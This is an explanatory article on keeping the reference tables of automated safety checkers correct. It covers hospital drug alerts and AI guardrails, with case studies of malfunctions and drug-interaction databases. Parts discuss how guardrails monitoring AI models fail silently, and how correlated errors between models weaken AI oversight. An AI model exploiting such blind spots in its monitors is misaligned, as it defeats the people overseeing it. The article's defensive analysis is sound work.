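# Keeping the reference data of AI safety checkers correct and current

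## What an automated checker looks up and how its table can be wrong

An automated safety checker is a program that examines an action or an answer before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. Hospitals run checkers on prescriptions, aircraft carry them to warn of high ground, and banks use them to find customers under sanctions. Developers now also place checkers, called guardrails, around AI models and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes guardrails as monitors that look at each proposed action and can stop it, change it or pass it up to a person before it runs.

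Many checkers compare their input with a reference table, a stored set of facts or rules such as a drug list, a map or a sanctions list. They have no medical or geographical judgement of their own. Some guardrails store their rules as statements in formal logic instead of rows of numbers, but these also depend on whoever extracted the rules from a policy document. In every case, a checker can make the comparison correctly and still give a wrong result because the stored facts or rules are wrong.

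### One dose through the checker

Suppose that a hospital gives its nurses an AI assistant that recommends doses. The assistant sometimes gets a dose wrong, so the hospital's software team puts a guardrail behind it, and every recommendation goes through the guardrail before it reaches the nurse's screen. The guardrail's reference table holds the largest single dose of each product that an adult may have. Three of its rows, for an invented painkiller, pelumide, look like this:

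| Code | Product | Maximum single dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4417 | pelumide tablets | 40 mg |
| 4418 | pelumide oral solution | 40 mg |
| 4419 | pelumide injection | 15 mg |

A nurse asks what to give a patient in pain after an operation, and the assistant recommends 60 mg of pelumide in tablets. The guardrail first has to find the drug and the amount in that answer and convert the drug into an identifier, a code that two systems use to refer to the same thing. Here the code is 4417. Pelumide tablets, solution and injection each have their own code, and real drug databases mostly work this way too. For example, cyclosporine has one code as eye drops, another as an oral solution and a third as a capsule (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*).

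Next the guardrail looks up 4417 and finds a maximum of 40 mg. Its rule is that a dose must not exceed the maximum, so it returns an alert for the 60 mg dose. If the assistant had recommended 30 mg, the guardrail would have returned a pass and the nurse would have seen the recommendation with nothing added.

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built a working checker with the same steps for two common painkillers, to compare with language models. The program uses text patterns to extract the medicine, doses and times from a question. It then looks up the rules for that ingredient and strength, checks the gap between doses and the 24-hour total, and returns yes or no. It has separate results for questions it cannot read, questions that lack a necessary fact, and products with no matching rule. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI pipeline with a smaller safety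 gate that uses a short table of dangerous combinations, such as the diarrhoea drug loperamide in a patient with a fever. The gate either refuses or adds a warning to the text.

### Five ways for the data to fail

A guardrail can carry out every step as its designers intended and still make two kinds of error. It can fail to raise an alert when it should (a missed alert, or "false negative" in the medical literature), or raise one when nothing is wrong (a false alarm, or "false positive").

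The simplest cause is a wrong entry. If someone typed 400 mg instead of 40 mg as the limit for pelumide tablets, the assistant's 60 mg dose would pass, resulting in a missed alert. If they typed 4 mg, the guardrail would stop every ordinary dose, resulting in false alarms. The table can also be wrong without a typing error. If the team stored a single limit of 40 mg for all forms of pelumide, the entry would be right for tablets but would let through a 30 mg injection, which is twice the proper maximum for injections.

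A stale entry is one that was right when somebody stored it but has since become wrong. For example, if the regulator lowers the maximum for tablets from 40 mg to 20 mg after reports of kidney damage and nobody updates the table, a recommendation of 30 mg passes, which is a missed alert. If the regulator instead raises the maximum to 60 mg, the guardrail keeps stopping doses of 50 mg, and each stop is a false alarm. To find stale entries, somebody has to compare the table with today's leaflet, because it still matches the leaflet the team copied it from. The longer a table goes without this check, the more of its rows are likely to be out of date.

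*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) lists changed clinical recommendations as one cause of malfunctioning hospital alerts. Some entries in a checker's table are more exposed to such changes than others. For example, the table in *MDIA* includes the American Heart Association's removal of clindamycin from the antibiotics it advises for preventing infection of the heart. An entry like this is correct only until the association next revises its advice.

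An omission is a fact that should be in the table but isn't. If the hospital's pharmacy begins to stock a pelumide skin patch and nobody adds a row for it, the guardrail searches for the patch's code and finds nothing. What happens next depends on how the programmers decided to treat an empty result, perhaps without much thought. If it means that no limit applies, every patch passes, and an excessive dose becomes a missed alert. If it means that the product is not permitted, the guardrail blocks harmless patches along with dangerous ones. Omissions need constant attention because new products keep appearing. Wright and colleagues observe that hospital drug databases often gain new medicines every day or every week, and they would like an automated job to notify the people who maintain the alerts each time.

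When an identifier no longer matches, the guardrail cannot find a fact that is in its table. Suppose the pharmacy reorganises its catalogue and gives pelumide tablets the code 9021, while the guardrail's table still lists the correct 40 mg under the old code, 4417. Every search for 9021 comes back empty, and if the guardrail treats an empty result as a pass, it no longer protects patients who take the tablets. An auditor who reads the table row by row will find no mistake, because the mismatch is between two systems, often run by different departments. Wright, Ai and colleagues explain in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that the pharmacy and the laboratory commonly control their own code lists, while the rules that depend on those codes are kept elsewhere.

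A changed code can also cause false alarms. Suppose the guardrail warns whenever a patient on pelumide has had no kidney test in the past month. If the laboratory gives the test a new code, the guardrail will not recognise the results and will keep warning about patients whose results came back yesterday. It would be worse if a pharmacy reused pelumide's old code, 4417, for another drug, because the search would then succeed and return pelumide's limit for that drug.

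In the last failure, the original table is correct and complete, but the guardrail has loaded or consulted only part of it. For example, the table's publisher sends out 5,000 rows every night, but one night the transfer stops after 3,000, and the row for pelumide is among those lost. If the guardrail treats an empty result as a pass, it misses the alert for every excessive dose of a drug in the lost rows. Wright and colleagues, in their study of alert malfunctions, describe a similar failure that can happen when an analyst moves a rule from the test system to the live one without the list of medicines it refers to.

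The guardrail may also read too few rows of a complete table. If the table lists a general limit of 40 mg for the tablets and then a limit of 20 mg for patients with kidney disease, a program that stops at the first matching row will pass 30 mg for such a patient. It can also raise false alarms if the unread rows contain exceptions that permit a higher dose for some patients.

### Why nobody reports a missed alert

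When the guardrail stops an ordinary 30 mg dose, the nurse sees a warning that makes no sense and will override it, complain, or call the help desk. When the guardrail lets 60 mg through, the screen looks the same as it does for a safe dose, so the nurse has no reason to suspect that a warning is missing. The log, if there is one, records a pass. If the patient becomes ill, the staff will probably look for the cause in the illness or the prescription long before they check row 4417.

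Research on hospital alerts supports this. In the same study of malfunctions, Wright and colleagues report that users are much more likely to notice and report an alert that should not have appeared than the absence of one that should have. An earlier paper by Wright, Hickman and colleagues, *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), identifies missing alerts as particularly hard to detect. The same asymmetry occurs in computer security. Fabio Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* reprints a passage on it from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. A faulty mechanism that works from a list of permissions tends to refuse people wrongly, which they soon notice, while one that works from a list of exclusions tends to let people in wrongly, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

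A missed alert can leave one indirect sign. If pelumide used to set off a few alerts every week and now sets off none, a person who counts alerts can see the drop. The skin patch would not leave this sign, because it never had a row and so never set off an alert.

A hospital that repairs its table only when staff complain will therefore remove mostly false alarms, and the missed alerts will remain. Removing false alarms is still worthwhile. Al Wahsh and colleagues connect interruptive alerts with alert fatigue, and a nurse who has learned to click past pointless warnings may also click past an important one.

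### A better model behind the same table

Improvements in AI models reduce the problem somewhat, since a guardrail that would let 60 mg through does no harm if the assistant never recommends 60 mg. But they don't improve the table, because designers deliberately keep the guardrail separate from the model.

They have good reasons for the separation. In the arrangement that *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) examines, the safety argument is supposed to rest on the guardrail alone, so that developers can retrain or replace the model without redoing the whole argument. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can audit, update or enforce a guardrail independently if it sits inside the agent. A check that shares its origin with the thing it checks is also likely to repeat the same misunderstanding. For this reason, a practitioner interviewed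 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants AI-generated code and its guardrails to be developed separately: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should."

Using a second AI model as the checker would remove the need for a table, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Giving the model the table and relying on it to apply the limits can also fail. When Kousar and colleagues supplied language models with the dosing facts, the models' answers became more accurate overall, but the models still approved doses ruled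 out by those facts. This is weaker evidence about the strongest current systems, because the two newest models in the test ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The simple rule checker could not replace the models either, because it could not read most of the questions, which people had written in everyday language.

The hospital therefore has grounds for keeping its separate guardrail, but doing so also keeps the risk that an outdated fact will overrule a correct model. In the earlier example, the regulator has raised the maximum for pelumide tablets to 60 mg, but the table still lists 40 mg. The assistant, working from the new guidance, correctly recommends 50 mg for a patient in severe pain, and the guardrail stops it. Some designs can cause further harm. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can return corrective feedback, after which the agent tries again; if it runs out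 of attempts, the guardrail blocks the action permanently and calls in a person. An assistant given such feedback might lower its recommendation to 40 mg. The guardrail would pass it, and the nurse would receive a recommendation for too small a dose, with no warning.

Errors in the table become more noticeable as the model improves. Suppose that in 10,000 recommendations the assistant exceeds the true limit 100 times. The guardrail catches all 100, but stale rows also make it stop 20 harmless doses, so one alert in six is false. The hospital then keeps the same table but installs a model that exceeds the limit only 10 times. The guardrail still stops the 20 harmless doses, so now two alerts in three are false. Nurses would have some reason to trust the guardrail less, even though it hadn't changed.

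Keeping the checker separate from the AI it checks also protects less than it seems to if both use the same source. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control electricity grids, points out that the usual monitor designs assume the monitor sees the true state of things. It also cites experiments in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict. If the hospital's assistant and its guardrail both take the maximum dose from the same out-of-date drug list, the assistant will recommend 40 mg, the guardrail will pass it, and their agreement will be no evidence that the dose is safe.

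### When the checker cannot decide

Sometimes a checker cannot complete its steps because the drug's name is unreadable, the table's server has stopped responding, or the search returns nothing. The checker fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it stops the action.

Failing open has a poor reputation in computer security, though some reputable software does it by default. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes it as a flaw and warns that, at the least, it gives administrators a false sense of security. It says the usual motive is to keep things running and save on support. Gatekeeper, which checks changes to a cluster (a group of computers that run software together) against an organisation's rules, fails open by default. Its documentation page *Failing Closed* states that the rules go unenforced whenever the checker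 is unreachable, and that a later audit should find any violations that got through.

Administrators can switch Gatekeeper to fail closed, but according to the same page, this can leave a cluster stuck. If somebody deletes every machine in the cluster, they also delete the checker. Adding a new machine requires the checker's approval, but the checker cannot run without a machine, so a person has to remove the requirement by hand. Massacci extends the objection beyond computers, arguing that refusing a request for information changes nothing, but refusing a pilot or a heating engineer control of a malfunctioning machine can be dangerous.

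The hospital faces the same difficulty with its skin patch. If the guardrail fails open, an excessive dose goes through. If it fails closed, a patient may wait in pain while the nurse looks for someone authorized to override the program. The program could instead show the recommendation with a plain notice that no limit was found, and let the nurse decide. To do this, it must distinguish "no matching rule" from "within the limit", as the checker by Kousar and colleagues does.

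None of these settings helps with a wrong or stale entry, because the search succeeds and the program has no failure to register. A missing entry may not register as a failure either. If a table lists only the drugs that need a warning, the guardrail treats any unlisted drug as needing none and passes the dose, even if it is set to fail closed.

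## Hospital alerts that stopped when a drug's code changed

Part of a drug alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston stopped working for more than three years because a rule contained an old code. The alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital wants patients on the drug to have a thyroid blood test every year, so its outpatient records system reminded the doctor if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by the system's internal code, 40.

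In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The researcher Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system for a study comparing several vendors' products. He opened the records of test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test, and no reminder appeared. Staff corrected the rule the next day. Wright and colleagues describe this malfunction and three others at the hospital in their 2016 paper.

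The demonstration was an accidental known-answer test, which runs an input whose correct result is known in advance. A deliberate test in 2010 could have missed the fault if it used a test patient from before the change, whose record would still have had code 40 and triggered the reminder as usual. Only a new test patient, with amiodarone entered as doctors were entering it by then and a start date more than a year earlier, would have revealed the fault.

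### Why the number of alerts fell so slowly

The rule's firing rate, the number of alerts it raised in a given time, gave little warning of the fault. Patients already taking amiodarone in November 2009 kept code 40 in their records, so the rule still found them. Only patients who started the drug later had the new code. The rule excluded patients in their first year of treatment, so the fault had no effect on these new patients before November 2010.

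After that, the number of alerts fell gradually rather than stopping on a single day. Some of the longer-standing patients came off the drug, and newer patients completed their first year on it without a reminder. The clearest sign of the fault on the hospital's graph is the jump at the end, when the corrected rule began to recognise both codes.

To estimate how many alerts had gone missing, Wright and colleagues took the daily counts from outside the faulty period and fitted a linear model to them:

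expected alerts on a day = a + b × date + c × weekend

The model includes the date because alert volumes usually grow over time. It also includes a weekend term, which is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days, because far fewer alerts appear at weekends. The fitting procedure chooses a, b and c so that the model matches the alert counts on normal days as closely as possible. For the faulty period, the model predicted 33,293 alerts. The rule raised 23,519, which leaves 9,774 missed alerts, or about 29% of those expected.

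This count of alerts is larger than the number of patients because the same reminder can appear many times for one person. Doctors may also have ordered some of the tests without a reminder. The estimate assumes that the number of alerts would have grown linearly for three years, and it comes without a margin of error.

Wright and colleagues recommend reliable communication between the people who change drug codes and the people who write alert rules. They also recommend software that shows which rules and order forms a changed code will affect. Banks face the same problem with a retired identifier in UK sanctions data.

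### Two stray conditions in a lead-screening rule

After the amiodarone discovery, the team graphed each of the system's 201 active alerts and looked for odd shapes. They immediately noticed the graph for a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, part of the regular testing that Massachusetts law requires. The reminder was meant to appear for children between 23 and 29 months old with no lead result in the previous six months. Its count dropped abruptly in 2009 and then reached zero, before an equally abrupt return in 2011. The matching reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

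To find out why, the team checked a separate database where staff who edited rules were supposed to record every change by hand. It showed no change to this rule since 2006. The team then found an automatic audit log in the system's source code that few people knew about. It listed several edits around the times when the alert stopped and restarted, but a logging bug meant the team couldn't work out their order or dates. Finally, the team had old backup tapes restored and compared the versions of the rule.

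Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking, without filling in which answers should count. The software treated an unfilled condition as false, so no child could meet the rule's requirements. More than two years later, somebody removed the two conditions, again without recording the change. The linear model's estimate is 176,708 lost alerts over 850 days, about 208 a day. The number of children affected is probably much lower, because the system generated the alert again whenever a new user opened a child's chart or somebody changed the chart.

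Wright and colleagues could not establish why the conditions were there. They suggest that an engineer meant to edit another rule and picked this one by mistake. If so, the engineer would have tested the other rule. A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works. Such a test, using one fictitious two-year-old with no lead result, could have caught the error. The hospital had no such tests for rules that nobody intended to change.

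### A flood of alerts and an empty drug class

The other two malfunctions at the hospital produced false alarms, and users reported both almost immediately. One followed a software upgrade that staff considered low-risk. The upgrade included a change to prevent clashes between variables with the same name in different parts of the program. The change wasn't supposed to affect the reminders, but they began to appear for the wrong patients, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. Across the system, 1,240,017 alerts appeared during the fault, compared with an expected 380,835. The hospital fixed it within a few days. The fault came from the change to the program that read the rules and codes, which were correct throughout.

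In the last case, a rule suggested aspirin or another antiplatelet drug to help prevent blood clots in patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule looked up the antiplatelet classes in a separate classification service instead of listing the drugs itself, which was meant to make it easier to maintain. In 2012, after a restart of the service's server, a database fault caused the service to list no drugs in those classes. The rule then found no patients taking an antiplatelet drug, so it raised the alert for everyone with coronary artery disease.

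Over 19 days the rule raised 94,343 alerts instead of an expected 24,751. Users complained early, but the fault lasted until the teams involved had traced it to the service. A setting to fail closed would not have helped, because an empty class looked like a valid answer. The same fault could just as easily have caused missed alerts, because the empty class would have stopped any rule that warned doctors against prescribing two antiplatelet drugs together. Checking the size of each class would have helped in both situations, since a class that loses all its members overnight is almost certainly broken.

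### How common these malfunctions are

The Brigham had built its own records system, whereas most American hospitals buy theirs. To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a contributing factor, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. Nobody was totally confident that their hospital would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

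The survey is good evidence that alerts malfunctioned at hospitals other than the Brigham, but it can't show how often this happens across the country. The sample was small and not representative. Officers who had struggled with a malfunction may have been more inclined to answer, and they could report only the malfunctions they knew about. Respondents did not say which records systems they used, though a check of recent posters to the mailing list suggested that nearly all worked with commercial ones.

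A larger collection followed in 2018. Wright and colleagues gathered 82 cases through 92 interviews at five organisations, an online form, and a search of alert counts and users' comments. They dropped 14 cases that lacked detail or turned out to be about something else. The remaining 68 came from 14 American sites, most of them with commercial systems. The team sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
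|---|---|---|
| Error in building the rule | 14 | An analyst types a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Error in designing the rule | 11 | An expert leaves one group of heparins, a type of blood thinner, out of the specification |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | The rule does not list a new brand of a drug |
| Defect in the records software | 10 | A bug scrambles diagnosis codes when staff import a rule |
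| Move between computer environments | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a batch of tested ones |
| New or changed values | 6 | The system starts to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working after maintenance |
| Mismatch between text and logic | 3 | The alert mentions a listed diagnosis but also appears for patients without one |
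| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | The person who enables the flu vaccine reminder each year is on leave |
| Shared component changed | 1 | An engineer edits a list of diagnoses for one rule and breaks another |

In 16 of the 68 cases, somebody had introduced or changed the codes or values that a rule depended on. The table also contains many ordinary mistakes in writing rules, so even a perfectly maintained drug list would not have prevented most of the malfunctions. In 37 cases the rule had been faulty from the day it went live. The other 31 rules worked at first and failed later, and often nobody noticed for a long time.

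Of the 68 cases, 33 were false alarms and 18 were missed alerts. In another 14, the alert appeared for the right patients but had the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in three it slowed the records system. The real share of missed alerts is probably higher, because users reported more than half of the cases and they seldom notice a missing alert.

### Lists by product and lists by ingredient

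One case in the 2018 collection involved carbamazepine, a drug whose level in the blood needs regular checks. A medical centre's rule listed the codes of the carbamazepine products that should trigger a reminder. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, staff added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could prescribe it, but they did not add it to the rule, so patients on Equetro got no reminders. An analyst found the omission by looking at prescriptions instead of alerts. Prescriptions for Tegretol-XR, a brand in the rule, had suddenly dipped because doctors were moving patients to Equetro.

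A hospital can avoid this kind of omission by listing the ingredient, so that every new product containing it joins the list automatically. This can also go wrong, as Wright and colleagues show in their 2022 case series on medication routes (the ways a drug enters the body). One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included the ingredient varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it for their eyes. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering whether the hospital's lists now contained it.

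Another of the nine cases in the series occurred at several organisations. Alerts that recommended beta-blockers for certain heart patients did not appear for those who used timolol eye drops. Timolol is a beta-blocker, but the eye drops treat glaucoma. In most of the cases the mistake was to ignore the route by which a drug is given, but one organisation made the mistake of relying on it. It had turned off duplicate-drug warnings whenever two drugs had different routes, which is sensible for a shampoo and a tablet. But doctors then got no warning when they prescribed an anticoagulant injection to a patient who was already taking anticoagulant tablets.

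Wright and colleagues advise hospitals to consider a route restriction for each drug in a rule, even if the drug has only one route, since manufacturers may add others. They also recommend searching for existing lists that contain both a form that acts on the whole body and a form that acts locally, such as a tablet and an eye drop of the same drug, since they have found that such lists are often wrong.

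### Finding a malfunction before users complain

Hospitals still learn of most malfunctions from their users. User reports revealed 37 of the 68 cases in the 2018 collection. In the earlier survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine had found any through ongoing testing. But at the Brigham, users often knew about malfunctions that the software developers and the leaders responsible for patient safety were mostly unaware of.

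A hospital can also read the comments that doctors type when they override an alert. This method uncovered five of the 68 cases, and three of the nine in the series on routes. One doctor whose patient was using cyclosporine drops overrode a reminder to check blood levels with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" However, the method can't detect an alert that has stopped appearing, because doctors have nothing to override.

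Counting alerts can sometimes reveal that some are missing. One hospital in the 2018 collection sent its orders for scans to an outside service, which advised whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault blocked the service's answers for four days, and no alerts appeared. Nobody complained, but the hospital found out because an automatic monitor detected that alerts from one rule, usually more than 1,000 a day, had dropped to zero.

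Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tested this approach at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital with a commercial records system. They studied 226 rules that the hospital had written itself and left out the drug-interaction checks, which came from outside suppliers. One researcher looked at up to five years of alert counts for each rule and picked out 21 rules that seemed odd.

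Four of the 21 were malfunctions that neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had known about. The first was another problem with identifiers. An alert was meant to direct doctors who ordered the anticoagulant enoxaparin to a standard set of orders. A dummy entry for enoxaparin, which doctors found when they searched for the drug, triggered the alert. During routine maintenance in 2015, the pharmacy made a new list with the real entry instead, and the number of alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10. The remaining alerts occurred because a few doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favourites.

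The second malfunction involved a flu vaccine alert that an analyst had to switch on by hand each autumn. In two seasons the analyst was on leave and nobody switched it on. The third alert asked for the height of cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It was tied to a department in the software and stopped appearing when somebody closed that department. The last alert was about antiplatelet drugs for heart patients. The number of these alerts at least doubled on the day in 2010 when somebody extended the list of drugs that should suppress them. A longer list should have reduced the number, and nobody could explain the rise.

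Another eight of the 21 oddities had innocent explanations. The researchers could not classify the remaining nine, even after searching work logs and talking to analysts. The records system had overwritten the earlier versions of edited rules, and the researchers considered it too expensive to trace every attribute of each rule. Some of the nine were probably malfunctions too. Counting only the four confirmed malfunctions, Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two a year.

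They also tried to automate the search with control charts. A control chart compares each week's or month's count with the long-run average and flags a rule if a count is more than three standard deviations away. In the type of chart they used, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so a rule that averages 100 alerts a month would be flagged below 70 or above 130. Other tests look for smaller but persistent changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average, or six in a row that steadily rise or fall. These tests might help detect a slow decline like the one in the amiodarone alerts.

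The charts could be used on 154 of the 226 rules, since the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, they flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the researcher had picked out by eye, which the study reports as a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of the flagged rules matched the researcher's choices. Both percentages measure agreement with one person's judgement, so they are weak evidence of how many malfunctions the charts would find. The study did not investigate the 44 extra rules, some of which may have been faulty. The charts also could not be used on the flu alert, whose count rises and falls with the seasons.

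A hospital also can't use changes in the count to find a rule that was faulty from the start, and more than half of the rules in the 2018 collection were. To find such rules, it has to test them with fictitious patients or have someone read them.

### The Mayo Clinic's review of overridden alerts

A more recent method, from the Mayo Clinic, starts with the alerts that staff ignore. Al Wahsh and colleagues examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which stop a user's work, in the clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023. They used the records system's reporting tool to sort the alerts by how often users took no action, and looked for sudden changes in the trend. They then showed the results to an existing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. When the panel could not explain an alert, the team interviewed the people who had built it and those who saw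 it.

Of the roughly 1,500 alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had a steady trend, and staff overrode them about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the remaining alerts. One of the eight asked doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. The panel explained that doctors triggered it by opening the medication list before the pharmacists had done their part. Another, about suicidal thoughts, relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Staff overrode it 98% of the time.

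The other three alerts had started firing much more often, and the team investigated one in detail. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. The number of these alerts had surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, although nobody had changed the rule and its logic contained no error. Around that time, the clinic had stopped requiring masks against COVID-19 except around high-risk patients. The bedside nurses who received the alert also felt that monitoring isolation was not their job. The team recommended sending it silently to the infection-control staff, for whom the clinic had designed it.

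The method let the panel review the most disruptive alerts in a single session with tools the clinic already had. But it cannot find missed alerts, because it covers only alerts that appeared. A high override rate does not prove that an alert is malfunctioning. About half of the interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which the clinic may have to keep even if staff dismiss them. Al Wahsh and colleagues give no figures for the alerts after the changes and leave the long-term effects on alert fatigue and patients to further research.

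### What US guidance asks hospitals to do

The federal office for health information technology, known as ONC, publishes checklists called the SAFER guides, with which hospitals can assess the safety of their records systems. The one on alerts, ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), covers most of the failures described above. It recommends that hospitals:

- review interruptive alerts periodically, and revise alerts in response to users' feedback, new medical knowledge and high override rates;
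- review their rules to keep them in line with updates to the drug database and other code lists;
- run statistical anomaly detection on the logs of alerts, and watch for malfunctions after upgrades and changes of codes;
- test both new and existing rules in the live system after any change to the rules and after major upgrades;
- run a yearly evaluation of the live system with a tool such as the Leapfrog Group's "flight simulator", which checks how ordering software and its alerts perform.

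If the Brigham had followed this advice in 2009, it would probably have caught the amiodarone fault through the second recommendation and the fault in the lead-screening rule through the fourth. The guide lets each hospital decide how often to review its alerts.

Hospitals in a Medicare programme on electronic records must assess themselves against the SAFER guides once a year, but need not put any of the practices into effect "to any degree", according to *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025). It was published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. For 2026, CMS asks hospitals to use the 2025 guides. ONC's overview page, *SAFER Guides* (2025), still directs them to the 2016 versions, but CMS sets the programme's requirements. A hospital can therefore meet the self-assessment requirement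 by truthfully reporting that it has done the assessment, even if nobody there monitors its alerts.

Neither the 2025 guide nor the Mayo Clinic study uses AI to review alert rules. The guide asks hospitals to run yearly tests of any AI used for ordering medication and to make sure that recommendations from predictive models come with explanations. The Mayo team relied on dashboards, its panel and interviews. AI could plausibly help with the work that the Oregon researchers could not complete, since current models can read rules and code lists much faster than an analyst. It would still need the earlier versions of those rules, which the Oregon system had overwritten.

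## Drug-interaction tables and why their suppliers disagree

A drug that is safe on its own can become dangerous when a patient takes it with another. For example, the antifungal ketoconazole slows the breakdown of the sleeping pill triazolam, so an ordinary dose of triazolam acts like a much larger one. Most American hospitals rely on a table from a specialist supplier, such as First Databank, Micromedex, Multum or Medi-Span, to warn doctors of such interactions.

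Each rule that failed at the Brigham had a clear purpose, so staff who looked at it could tell it was wrong. It is harder to tell when an interaction table is wrong, because suppliers who read much the same medical literature list very different pairs of drugs.

### How editors build a table

Editors of these tables draw on a growing literature. The web standards body W3C (2019) reports that PubMed indexed a little over 6,000 publications on drug interactions for 2000 and more than 9,000 for 2018. Merative's staff monitor about 8,500 journals, according to its *Micromedex Editorial Process*. Wolters Kluwer's *Why are our solutions trusted globally?* states that nearly 150 clinicians work on Medi-Span and follow the literature daily, and that a clinician verifies the results of difficult test cases.

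Both documents are marketing material, and editors themselves describe a less orderly process. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* (Romagnoli, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) is based on interviews with editors and other specialists who judge this evidence. Most reviews began with a question from a colleague or client, or with a new paper, and the specialist then searched online until they felt they had enough evidence. Nobody described keeping a systematic record of the sources read for each drug pair, and one person found it easier to search again from scratch. When a report turns out to be wrong, an editor without such a record cannot easily find the entries that rest on it.

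The evidence on drug interactions is often thin. Scheife, Hines and colleagues (2015), in *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence*, explain that much of it consists of reports on single patients, reviews of old records and predictions from laboratory work. Controlled studies in relevant patients are rare, and for some pairs of drugs they would be unethical. Editors must therefore decide how much evidence is enough to list an interaction. Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* (2023) accepts a study of six or more people, or a case report that scores at least 5 on a ten-question scale for judging whether the interaction caused the harm. It excludes interactions seen only in animals or test tubes. A supplier with a lower threshold could list many more pairs without either supplier making a mistake.

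Editors then grade each pair. Micromedex uses four grades, from "contraindicated", for drugs that a patient should not take together, down to "minor". Editors also decide whether a warning should cover a whole class of drugs. Nobody has studied alcohol with every benzodiazepine (a family of sedatives), but Scheife and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that they all interact with it. For ketoconazole's family of antifungals, however, a single row would hide large differences between the drugs. Ketoconazole raises the body's exposure to triazolam 22-fold and itraconazole 27-fold, but fluconazole raises it only 4.4-fold.

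Suppliers update their tables at different intervals. The French medicines agency revises its interaction list, the Thesaurus, once a year, whereas the five online checkers compared in *Agreement of Different Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers for Proton Pump Inhibitors* (2024) generally change every week. Some online tables have no version numbers. *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy* (2026) warns that its results from Lexicomp and Medscape reflect what those sites contained between 11 and 16 July 2026. Anyone investigating a missed alert a year later would struggle to show what an unversioned table listed when the alert was missed.

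Finally, hospitals edit the table again. They can set a minimum severity for interaction alerts, raise the threshold for dose warnings or turn off duplicate-drug warnings for certain drug classes, as Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

### How few entries the tables share

*Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) matched the tables of First Databank, Micromedex and Multum to a common set of drug names. Together the tables contained 8.6 million pairs of products, of which 79% were in only one table and 5% were in all three. Because these are pairs of products, not ingredients, one editorial decision about two ingredients can add many pairs.

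The researchers also ran each table on the same prescriptions. First Databank's would have raised 25 alerts per 1,000, Multum's 84 and Micromedex's 145. Multum had the largest table, at 4.8 million pairs, so a table's size doesn't reliably predict how often it will interrupt a doctor. The number of alerts depends largely on whether doctors prescribe the listed pairs.

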